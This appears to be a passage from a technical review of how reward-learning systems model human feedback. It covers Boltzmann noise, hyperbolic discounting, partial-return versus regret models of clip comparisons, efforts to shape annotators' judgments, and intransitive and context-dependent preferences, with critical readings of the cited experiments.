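Even when errors are random, one value of β may not suit every kind of feedback. Designers have often used a single constant, such as 1, for all of them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this practice in an induced-value experiment with seven people. Each participant saw a table of the points for each tile colour on a 10-by-10 grid, plus a 250-point bonus for reaching the goal. For each of five such tables, they steered a marker with the arrow keys to give five demonstrations, then compared five pairs of ready-made paths.

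The comparisons were easy because participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The game used for demonstrations was designed to be hard. It moved six steps a second, and the marker kept moving in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the tables and used that value to infer the fifth. For demonstrations, the fitted β recovered the points better than a β of 1 did (p = 0.02). For comparisons, where people were close to perfect, it made no significant difference (p = 0.34). The gain was clearest when the system also chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

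The experiment shows that β depends on the interface. It does not show that demonstrations are generally noisier than comparisons, because the experimenters made the demonstrations noisier, and seven people are too few to tell how much β varies between people. The sliding marker also gives a reason to doubt that more serious errors are rarer. A player who reacts a sixth of a second late will do so whatever the colour of the next tile, unless they take more care when a mistake would be worse.

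Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is unknown, and the arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 2 points less than the best one. Under the true reward function, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most 14% if β is 1, and at most 0.005% if β is 5. A system that assumes β is 5 will therefore all but rule out the true reward function because of one mistake. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes.

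Their simulations also qualify the earlier advice to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when teachers were careful, but less informative when they were careless. This is because a careless person choosing among all possible paths often produces one that reveals little about their preferences, whereas the system can pick two paths that would be informative to compare.

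The noise can also change within one person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning. Someone trying restaurants in a new city makes early choices from poor estimates, so the paper replaces the true reward in the formula with an estimate that approaches it over time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes altering β in reward-model training so that comparisons likely to have been affected by bias count for less. Both papers propose better formulas, and neither proposal can be right if β is a constant of human nature.

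### Plans that change as the date approaches

The errors discussed so far affect how well people pursue a fixed goal, but their ranking of options can also change over time. Standard planning models discount the future exponentially, so each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. When someone compares $100 on one day with $110 on the next, the delay before the first payment reduces both values by the same proportion. Under these models, the person therefore has the same preference a month ahead as on the day.

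Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward delayed by d days by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra day's wait matters a great deal for a reward due now and very little for one due in a month. With k = 1, the values are as follows:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Preferred |
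|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.17 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Neither |
| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

This person plans to wait for the $110, keeps to the plan for three weeks, and abandons it in the last nine days. A k of 1 is extreme, but any k above 0.1 produces a reversal for these two sums, and the reversal comes later when k is smaller. Random error could also make someone change their mind, but it would not consistently favour the earlier payment as the date came near. A learner that assumes exponential discounting has to treat either the plan or the final choice as an error.

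*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of such choices by 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between about a tenth of the average monthly household income immediately and 10% more in a year, which in the United States meant $500 or $550. For those who took the money now, the later sum rose to $600 and then, if they still refused, to $750. For those who waited, it fell to $510 and then $505. The survey then delayed both payments by a year, so someone who had switched at $600 chose between $500 in 12 months and $600 in 24. People show present bias, the pattern that hyperbolic discounting predicts, if they are more patient about the distant pair than the near one.

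Ruggeri and colleagues tested for present bias and several other departures from consistent discounting, such as treating gains differently from losses. They found each departure in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one. Differences between countries explained only 8% of the variation in present bias. The rates of the four main departures, which included present bias, ranged from 13.8% to 40.1%, so at least about 60% of participants did not show present bias. Present bias is also different from impatience. Where inflation was high, people discounted the future more steeply but were less likely to show present bias, perhaps because they wanted the earlier payment even when both payments were in the future.

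The money was hypothetical, which Ruggeri and colleagues defend by citing studies in which real and imagined payments gave similar results. A more serious limit here is that everyone answered in one sitting. The survey shows that people rank near and distant pairs differently, but it did not follow anyone through the year to see whether they changed their mind. The later questions also used sums close to each person's switching point, where the Boltzmann model predicts inconsistent choices, so some of those who looked present-biased may only have been undecided.

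Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that if people discount hyperbolically, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of their reward function to identify the best policy for them, even with more data.

### Allowing for temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, put hyperbolic discounting inside the choice model and let the algorithm infer it along with the person's preferences. In their example, Alice sets off for lunch at a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose the café is worth 25 to her and is five steps away, the doughnut is worth 12 and is three steps away, and her discount rate k is 1 per step. At the start, the discounted values are 4.2 for the café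 and 3 for the doughnut. At the door of the doughnut shop, they are 8.3 for the café, which is still two steps away, and 12 for the doughnut.

Alice is naive, meaning she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she does foresee it. Beth takes a seven-step detour that avoids the shop. The detour lowers the café's value at the outset to 3.1, which is still higher than the doughnut's.

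The algorithm compares many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and degree of foresight. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh how well each one explains the walk, and usually several explain it well. Alice might have preferred that particular doughnut shop all along, or she might not have known that another branch was nearer. Beth's detour would also make sense if she was heading for a noodle shop and did not know it had closed.

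Evans and colleagues then gave the algorithm three walks by one person, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. It calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, as a simple count of visits would suggest.

To check whether such conclusions were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated several explanations. They gave the highest ratings to those in which the walker yielded to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without that evidence. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the algorithm's top three, with false beliefs and plain preference ahead of temptation.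 In the third, 50 participants saw the three walks, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café.

The paper treats that 54% as agreement with the algorithm's 59%, but 27 people out of 50 is weak evidence for that. The sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way (the paper gives 7), so the true split could be even. The answers do show that many people do not equate what someone chooses most often with what they like best.

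### Choosers and observers

The participants in those experiments were observers who did not walk to a café themselves, so their answers are evidence about how people explain behaviour rather than how they behave. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and name finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

How people act is easy to confuse with how observers expect them to act, because some of the best-known support for Boltzmann-type models comes from studies of observers. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model how people work out someone's goals from their movements. They propose that an observer expects other people to plan more or less rationally given their beliefs, and reasons backwards from the action to the goal. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested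 several such models in two experiments. Ghosal and colleagues' history of the Boltzmann model in machine learning lists a 2007 paper by Baker's group alongside algorithms for learning from demonstrations.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studied how people infer others' preferences from simple choices. Participants ranked 47 choices between sets of items, such as sweets, by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked item X. For example, one chooser took a single X over a bag of four other sweets, while another took a bag containing X and three other sweets over a single sweet.

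The Boltzmann formula explains why the first choice is stronger evidence that the chooser likes X. Suppose every other sweet is worth 1. If X is also worth 1, the first chooser has a 5% chance of taking it over the bag of four; if X is worth 4, the chance is 50%. For the second chooser, the same change raises the probability of the choice made only from 95% to nearly 100%. Participants' rankings agreed with a model that inverts the formula to infer preferences from choices. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect choosers always to pick the option they valued most.

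These results are good evidence that people use something like the Boltzmann model when they interpret others' choices. But the choosers were hypothetical, so the results cannot show whether the model describes how anyone actually chooses. Evans and colleagues argue that people are skilled at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings, which is plausible for choices about lunch. However, an algorithm that reproduces observers' judgments will also reproduce their mistakes. A direct test of observers' accuracy would be to show them the recorded paths of people who had been given a table of points, as in Ghosal's grid, and count how often the observers guess the right table.

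## What do people compare when they judge two pieces of behaviour?

A system that learns from a person's choice between two clips of a robot has to assume something about what the person compared. The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards that the robot collects within each clip. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this assumption in 2017. According to *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), most of the literature on learning from preferences still uses it, including work on language models.

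Total reward is the natural score for a complete run of a task, since it is what the designer wants the robot to maximise. But a clip usually lasts only a few steps, because hardly anyone could compare two hour-long drives, and it may end before the robot's actions have their consequences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return (the sum of the rewards within the clip) because nothing bad has happened in it yet, but most people would prefer the second.

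### Three ways to score a clip

Two alternatives to partial return take account of what the robot could have achieved. Let V\*(s) be the total reward that the robot can expect from situation s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The three scores are

Partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Change in expected return = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

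Regret = sum over the clip's actions of [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

Regret measures how much expected reward the robot lost by not taking the best available actions. It is zero for the best action and positive for any other. Each choice model applies the logistic function to the difference between the two clips' scores, as Bradley-Terry does. Because lower regret is better, the regret model reverses the order of subtraction: P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

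Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the robot starts five steps from its goal, so V\*(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will pick each clip 50% of the time. The first clip leaves the robot three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second leaves it seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will pick the first clip with probability σ(4), or about 98%.

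Here regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, as it always is when each action has only one possible outcome. The two scores differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and pays $100 one time in a thousand, so buying it loses 90 cents on average.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
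| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Buying a ticket that wins | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Walking past the ticket shop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people judge outcomes, they will nearly always choose the clip with the winning ticket. If they judge decisions, the regret model predicts that 71% will choose the clip in which nobody buys a ticket.

All three models make the same predictions when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. Comparing whole trajectories is therefore one way to avoid the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this when simulating human feedback, on the grounds that partial-return labels for short clips do not match people's judgments. However, a choice between two long trajectories gives little information about which actions led to the preference.

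### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues compared the models in an induced-value experiment. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a van drives on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1 and a roadblock takes $1 away. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the trip. After practising on teaching maps and driving two trips on the test map, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. They could choose left, right, "same" or "can't tell". Everyone received a flat $5, so the experiment relied on participants adopting the van's goal without a financial incentive.

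The researchers recruited 143 people. They removed 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. Every model here predicts that people will avoid the sheep, so the exclusions do not obviously favour any of them. But the results describe only the third of participants who understood the game and paid attention.

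On held-out preferences, the log loss was 0.69 for uninformed guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56 for the choice a participant made. None of these is high, although the ranking is clear. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models favour different clips, so the gap between the models might well differ for randomly chosen clips.

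A more direct test compares pairs with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people's choices still correlated with the change in the van's prospects, that is, whether it ended up better or worse placed than it began (a rank correlation of about 0.3, p < 0.0001). This correlation would not be expected if people judged only by partial return.

Knox and colleagues then fitted a separate weight to each component of regret. Regret gives equal weight to the partial return, the value of the end position and the value of the start position, with the last counted negatively. The fitted weights were 1.0, 0.94 and −0.53. Participants gave the van's end position almost as much weight as what it earned on the way, but they gave its starting position only about half the weight that the regret model does. The weighted model had a log loss of 0.55. Partial return alone achieves about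 half of the weighted model's improvement over guessing, and regret about four-fifths.

### From preferences to behaviour

The researchers also checked what a system would learn from these preferences. For each choice model, they fitted a reward function to the preferences, computed the best way to drive under that function, and scored that driving by the true rewards. Random driving scores 0, the best possible driving scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

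Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on all 1,812 preferences. When the researchers split the data into training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference was not significant for the smallest sets (p = 0.076).

These figures overstate how well partial return does, because the researchers collected some of the data to help it. From the 1,437 preferences gathered in the first round, the regret model learned to drive almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, while the partial-return model scored −12.7. (A van that never finishes its trip keeps adding to its petrol bill, so a policy can do far worse than random.) The researchers then added two kinds of pair, including pairs in which one clip's trip ends sooner than the other's. When they removed only the early-ending clips, the partial-return model's score returned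 to −12.7.

### Why adding a constant can reverse the task

The early-ending clips matter because fitting the partial-return model only to clips of equal length cannot determine a constant c added to the reward for every step. Adding c raises the partial return of every three-step clip by 3c, so the difference between any two such clips stays the same, and so does the predicted preference.

The best behaviour, however, may depend on c. Suppose the robot that gets a reward of −1 per step is five steps from its goal. Going straight there gives a total reward of −5, and wandering for 100 steps gives −100. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, so the totals become 5 and 100. The robot should now avoid the goal for as long as it can, although the model's predictions about people's choices between clips of equal length have not changed.

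The constant c does no harm if every run of the task lasts the same number of steps, because all runs then gain the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to a fixed length. They instead assign zero reward to everything after a trip ends. A clip that ends after one move then gains c while a full-length clip gains 3c, and people's choices between them reveal the constant. This works only if people also regard the time after the trip as worth nothing. Someone who wants the van back for another job might not.

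The regret model does not have this weakness. Adding 2 to every reward makes the final step into the goal a mistake, when before it was the right move, so the model's predictions change too. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited preferences generated by the model are always enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret if and only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips that come top in the comparisons show which actions are optimal in each situation, and those actions define the best policies.

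Partial return fails this test in two further cases. The first is a choice involving risk. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and refusing it yields nothing. People who make no errors prefer a clip of the win to a clip of the refusal, and the refusal to the loss. They would give the same answers if the win were 9, which would make the gamble a bad one, so the learner can't tell from their answers whether the gamble is worth taking. It could infer the sizes of the rewards if people made random errors of the Boltzmann form, but it would then depend on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way. The second case is a clip of a single step. Its partial return includes no later rewards, so the learner can't infer from people's choices how heavily to discount the future.

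Identifiability makes a model convenient if it is true, but an identifiable model can still misdescribe people. Knox and colleagues found a sign that learning suffers more when the regret model is the one that is wrong. In simulations, they generated preferences with one model and learned from them with the other. Learning with partial return from regret-based preferences worked better than the reverse. The regret model also takes a lot of computation to fit, because scoring a clip under a candidate reward function requires knowing the best behaviour under that function, and the candidate changes at every step of training. For the delivery game, the researchers approximated the best behaviour with a library of policies prepared in advance for 70 other reward functions, and a language model would need something much larger.

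### How a wrong assumption can still work

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems built on partial return have worked so well if people do not judge by it. Suppose people judge by regret, and a system fits the partial-return formula to their choices. The number it learns for each action is then the negative of the action's regret, not the reward. With perfect learning, the best action in every situation gets 0 and all others get less. A robot that maximises the total of these numbers will choose the same actions as one that maximises the true reward. It will also learn faster, because each number already reflects the action's effect on later reward.

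The constant is a problem again when learning is imperfect. Comparisons between clips of equal length fix only the differences between these numbers, so the numbers for the best actions may be slightly above or below 0. If the numbers along some circular route add up to more than 0, the robot does best by repeating that route forever. If every circular route adds up to less than 0, the robot will hurry to end the task, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds and compared this robot with one that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the totals for circular routes correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

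### Judging without knowing the best move

The regret model assumes that people can tell good moves from bad ones. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find. The regret model still predicted people's preferences better than the partial return model did, but it might not do so in fields where the people judging are novices.

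Assmus and colleagues object that people who don't know the best policy cannot meaningfully estimate regret. They assume instead that a person adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how well that robot will do from there. Someone who has just seen a robot walk away from its goal may expect it to keep walking away, and so to score below the −7 that a perfect robot would achieve from the same spot.

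Marklund and Van Roy proposed a related model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also adopts it. In this model, a clip's score is its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards in the clip plus the further reward the person expects from its final situation. That expectation may be wrong, so someone who prefers a clip in which the robot turns left may want what is on the left, or may wrongly believe that the goal is there. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can work out the person's goals whatever the person believes.

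All these models give weight to the end of the clip, and the delivery data support that. The data are less helpful for deciding whose future the participants had in mind. All the participants had learned the rules and passed a test on them, so their expectations were probably fairly accurate, and they had no reason to think the van would keep driving badly.

### Changing the people to suit the model

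Researchers can instead keep a formula and try to influence people to choose as it predicts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, mostly with the delivery game, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). In each experiment, a control group compared clips with no attempt to influence its choices.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the figure. This was a proof of concept, because displaying these figures requires already knowing the reward function. In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate the statistic, practised on 18 pairs, most of them with feedback, and then answered a question that named it. For partial return, the question was "which path has the highest score so far?" In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery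 game and were then tested on a different game with a spaceship and new rewards.

In the third experiment, only the wording of the question differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so regret and change in expected return were no longer equivalent. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

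The table gives the share of choices each target model would predict if people made no errors. The last column shows whether the target model's log loss was significantly lower than in the control group.

| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Choices predicted (control → treated) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
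| Showing the statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% → 86% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% → 73% | No |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
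| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | No |
| New wording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 68% → 69% | No |
| New wording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% → 61% | No |

In the training experiment, its follow-up and the first wording experiment, the control groups, whom nobody had tried to influence, made choices that fitted regret 13 to 15 percentage points better than partial return. This supports the 2022 finding with new participants and, in one case, a new game. With random tunnels, the control group's choices fitted change in expected return and regret about equally well, so it remains open whether people judge a lucky gamble by its outcome or by whether it was a good decision.

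Regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. On seven-point scales, the regret-trained participants found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult), and they gave lower ratings to their own ability to work out the statistic (4.6 against 6.0). The training may also have had little room to improve the results, because the control group already followed regret 73% of the time. The wording for change in expected return unintentionally moved choices significantly closer to the regret model instead.

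The significance levels deserve some caution. The tests treat each answer as an independent observation, but in most of these experiments each group had only nine or ten people, who gave about 50 answers each, so one person with an unusual reading of the question could affect a tenth of a group's data. Excluding participants may also have undone some of the random assignment. In the training experiment, the researchers removed and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group.

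### Better measurement or mere compliance?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they tried to change how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself. There is a good case for this, because "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide whether to judge results or decisions, and their choice then has to be guessed. A more definite question removes some of the guesswork, as it does in any survey.

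A closer fit to the target model cannot show that measurement has improved, because someone who obeys an instruction perfectly will fit the model perfectly, whatever they want. A better test is whether the learned reward function leads to better behaviour, as judged by the true reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this test too, although they compared the results by eye rather than with significance tests. Data from people who were shown the statistic led to near-optimal driving more often than the control data did, for both models. So did data from people trained in regret, and data collected with both new wordings in the game without tunnels.

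Training people in partial return had the opposite result. The system learned worse reward functions from their choices, even though those choices fitted the target model 22 percentage points better than the control group's did. The likely cause is again the constant, since the researchers had not selected enough clips with early endings for this experiment. When they added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, the learned driving improved. The participants had followed a model that discards information the system needs, and they were not convinced by it. Asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, while the regret group gave its own rule 6.3.

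Training also changes what the participant is doing. A person who answers "which path has the highest score so far?" is reporting a sum, which they can do only because they have been taught the score for every move. An annotator deciding which of two replies is more tactful has no such scores to add up. Rewording the question is the only one of the three methods that relies solely on the person's own judgment, so it is the best candidate for improving measurement. However, it had the weakest effects, and only one of the four attempts moved choices significantly towards its target.

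### What carries over to language models

In most comparisons of language-model answers, the annotator sees one prompt and two complete answers, and each answer counts as a single action. Under partial return, the choice depends on r(x, A) − r(x, B), the difference between the two answers' immediate rewards. Under regret, it depends on Q\*(x, A) − Q\*(x, B), because both answers start from the same prompt and V\*(x) cancels. Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the training data, the loss and the resulting network are the same under both models. The delivery game's evidence against partial return is therefore not evidence that reward models for single answers are fitted with the wrong formula.

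The meaning of the score does change. Suppose a user asks a vague question. One response is a guess that is worth 3 to the user and ends the conversation. Another is a clarifying question that is worth nothing in itself but leads to an answer worth 5. If annotators look only at the immediate reward, they will pick the guess 95% of the time (σ(3)). If they think ahead, they will pick the clarifying question 88% of the time (σ(2)), and the reward model will learn to score it 2 points higher than the guess.

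That score already includes the value of the later answer, so adding up scores over the whole conversation would count the answer twice, once when the model asks its question and again when it replies. The developers of early chat systems such as ChatGPT avoided this by treating each reply as a separate task and ignoring what came afterwards. Knox and colleagues call that decision unexplained if the score is an immediate reward, since conversations continue. If the score reflects regret, ignoring the future is correct because the score already includes its value.

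The constant is also harmless as long as the model gives exactly one answer to each prompt. It would matter if developers added up the learned scores over a conversation whose length the model could control. A constant that was too high would reward the model for prolonging the conversation, and one that was too low would reward it for ending the conversation early.

The three choice models also make different predictions when annotators compare unfinished pieces of longer work. For example, if two coding agents are stopped after ten minutes, one may have passed more tests while the other has fixed a design flaw that would have caused problems later. An annotator who judges by the results so far will choose the first agent, while one who looks ahead may choose the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models in longer tasks like these.

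## Can each option be given a single score?

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return can score the same clip differently, but each gives it a single number, as a reward model does for an answer. Researchers have looked for people whose choices cannot be explained by giving each option a single number. Developers also need that number to represent the preferences of many annotators, who may want different things.

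### Circular preferences in one person

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic attempt to show that an individual can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Tversky used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
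| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the chance of winning as a shaded slice of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Someone who ignores such small differences will take the bigger prize each time, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The difference in chance between A and E is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose E over A, and then no set of five scores can reproduce all their choices.

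Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair. By Tversky's test, most of the eight broke weak stochastic transitivity, meaning their usual choices ran in a circle. Because the students were screened, the experiment could show whether circular preferences exist, but not how common they are. But in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's test found violations too easily, and under their corrected test only one of the eight students broke the rule significantly.

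Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested a different idea in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Perhaps a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes from one moment to the next. Whatever the ranking is, someone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Averaging over all the moments gives

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

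Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each breaks weak transitivity. They still satisfy this rule, because they pick A over C 40% of the time and 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is below the limit of 1. Someone who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 60% of the time, satisfies weak transitivity but breaks this rule, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and ran a version of Tversky's experiment with new participants. They found that most individuals' choices were compatible with preferences that vary but are always transitive.

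That finding supports transitivity but counts against giving each option a single score. The Boltzmann model holds a person's scores fixed and adds independent errors, whereas here the ranking itself changes. No fixed scores can produce the 60% circle, but a person whose ranking changes over time could, even if they were consistent at every moment.

Michael Birnbaum objected in 2011 that the analysis uses only the overall rate for each pair. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all occasions, and the opposite on the rest. Every rate is 50%, so this person passes the test even though their preferences are never transitive. A researcher could detect this only by looking at which answers occur together.

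Choices may also pass a test of transitivity only because there are too few of them to reveal a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails and checks whether the data can rule that out. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated choices, but the formula gives an idea of how much data it needs. If a person picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time in each of three pairs, it takes about 105 answers per pair for the expected result to reach the 5% significance threshold. At 55%, it takes about 420. With 20 answers per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, the person would have to pick the higher-ranked option about 73% of the time.

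Five options make ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 ways of picking a favourite in each pair amount to a ranking, so someone with no consistent ranking would seldom look transitive by luck. The method of classifying people also matters. In a commentary on the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that the study identified intransitive participants with a numerical index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using weak transitivity and the varying-rankings model.

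Researchers can also design gambles that can lead people to choose in a circle. Suppose A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but A pays more than B five times out of nine, as does B against C and C against A. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna used gambles of this kind in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018) and reported circular choices in the predicted direction.

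*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* reports that a review by Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues found little evidence that people violate weak transitivity but plenty that they violate strong transitivity. Tversky and Edward Russo proved that strong transitivity is equivalent to the rule that if people choose X over Z more often than they choose Y over Z, they also choose X over W more often than Y over W. The Bradley-Terry model can be right only if people follow this rule, because the model gives each option the same strength in every comparison.

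Suppose a reader choosing between two essays on different subjects picks each half the time. An editor then corrects one spelling mistake in the first essay. The reader always prefers the corrected version to the original but is still torn between it and the second essay. Strong transitivity would require the corrected version to beat the second essay at least as often as it beats the original, which is every time. The reader has no circular preferences, but giving each essay a single score still can't account for these choices, because a small difference decides the choice between similar options but hardly matters when the options are dissimilar.

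### Judgments of language-model answers

To find a circle in one annotator's judgments, a researcher needs at least three answers to the same prompt and that annotator's choice on all three pairs. Preference datasets rarely contain this, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human judgments of long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*, but the violation rates they report are for AI judges. The Chatbot Arena votes don't help either, because they come from many different people.

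Jahan and colleagues tested AI judges and found circular preferences in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The median document had no circles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one, depending on the judge. The highest rate for a single document was 30.4% of all triples of summaries, by Mistral Small, compared with the 25% expected from a judge that chose at random between each pair.

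These rates matter to developers who use AI judges to produce training labels, but they are poor estimates of how people behave. A low rate is also not a sign of good judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found that judges asked to reason step by step before comparing two answers were more accurate but also produced more circles.

### When a third option changes the choice

Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three context effects that violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose phone A costs $200 and runs for 10 hours, phone B costs $300 and runs for 15 hours, and buyers split evenly between them. A shop then adds a third phone. The shares below are invented, and the last column keeps the odds between A and B at one to one, as the Boltzmann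 model requires.

| Effect | Phone added | Shares of A, B and the new phone | Boltzmann shares, given the new phone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $320, 14 hours (worse than B in both respects) | 40%, 60%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Compromise | $400, 20 hours (makes B the middle option) | 25%, 45%, 30% | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| Similarity | $301, 15 hours (almost a copy of B) | 50%, 25%, 25% | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% |

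The attraction effect is the most damaging of these to theory because no random utility model allows it, even one with correlated errors. In these models, an extra option can only take buyers away from the others, but in the example, adding a phone that nobody wants leads more people to buy B. The similarity effect breaks IIA but is compatible with random utility if the errors for similar options are correlated.

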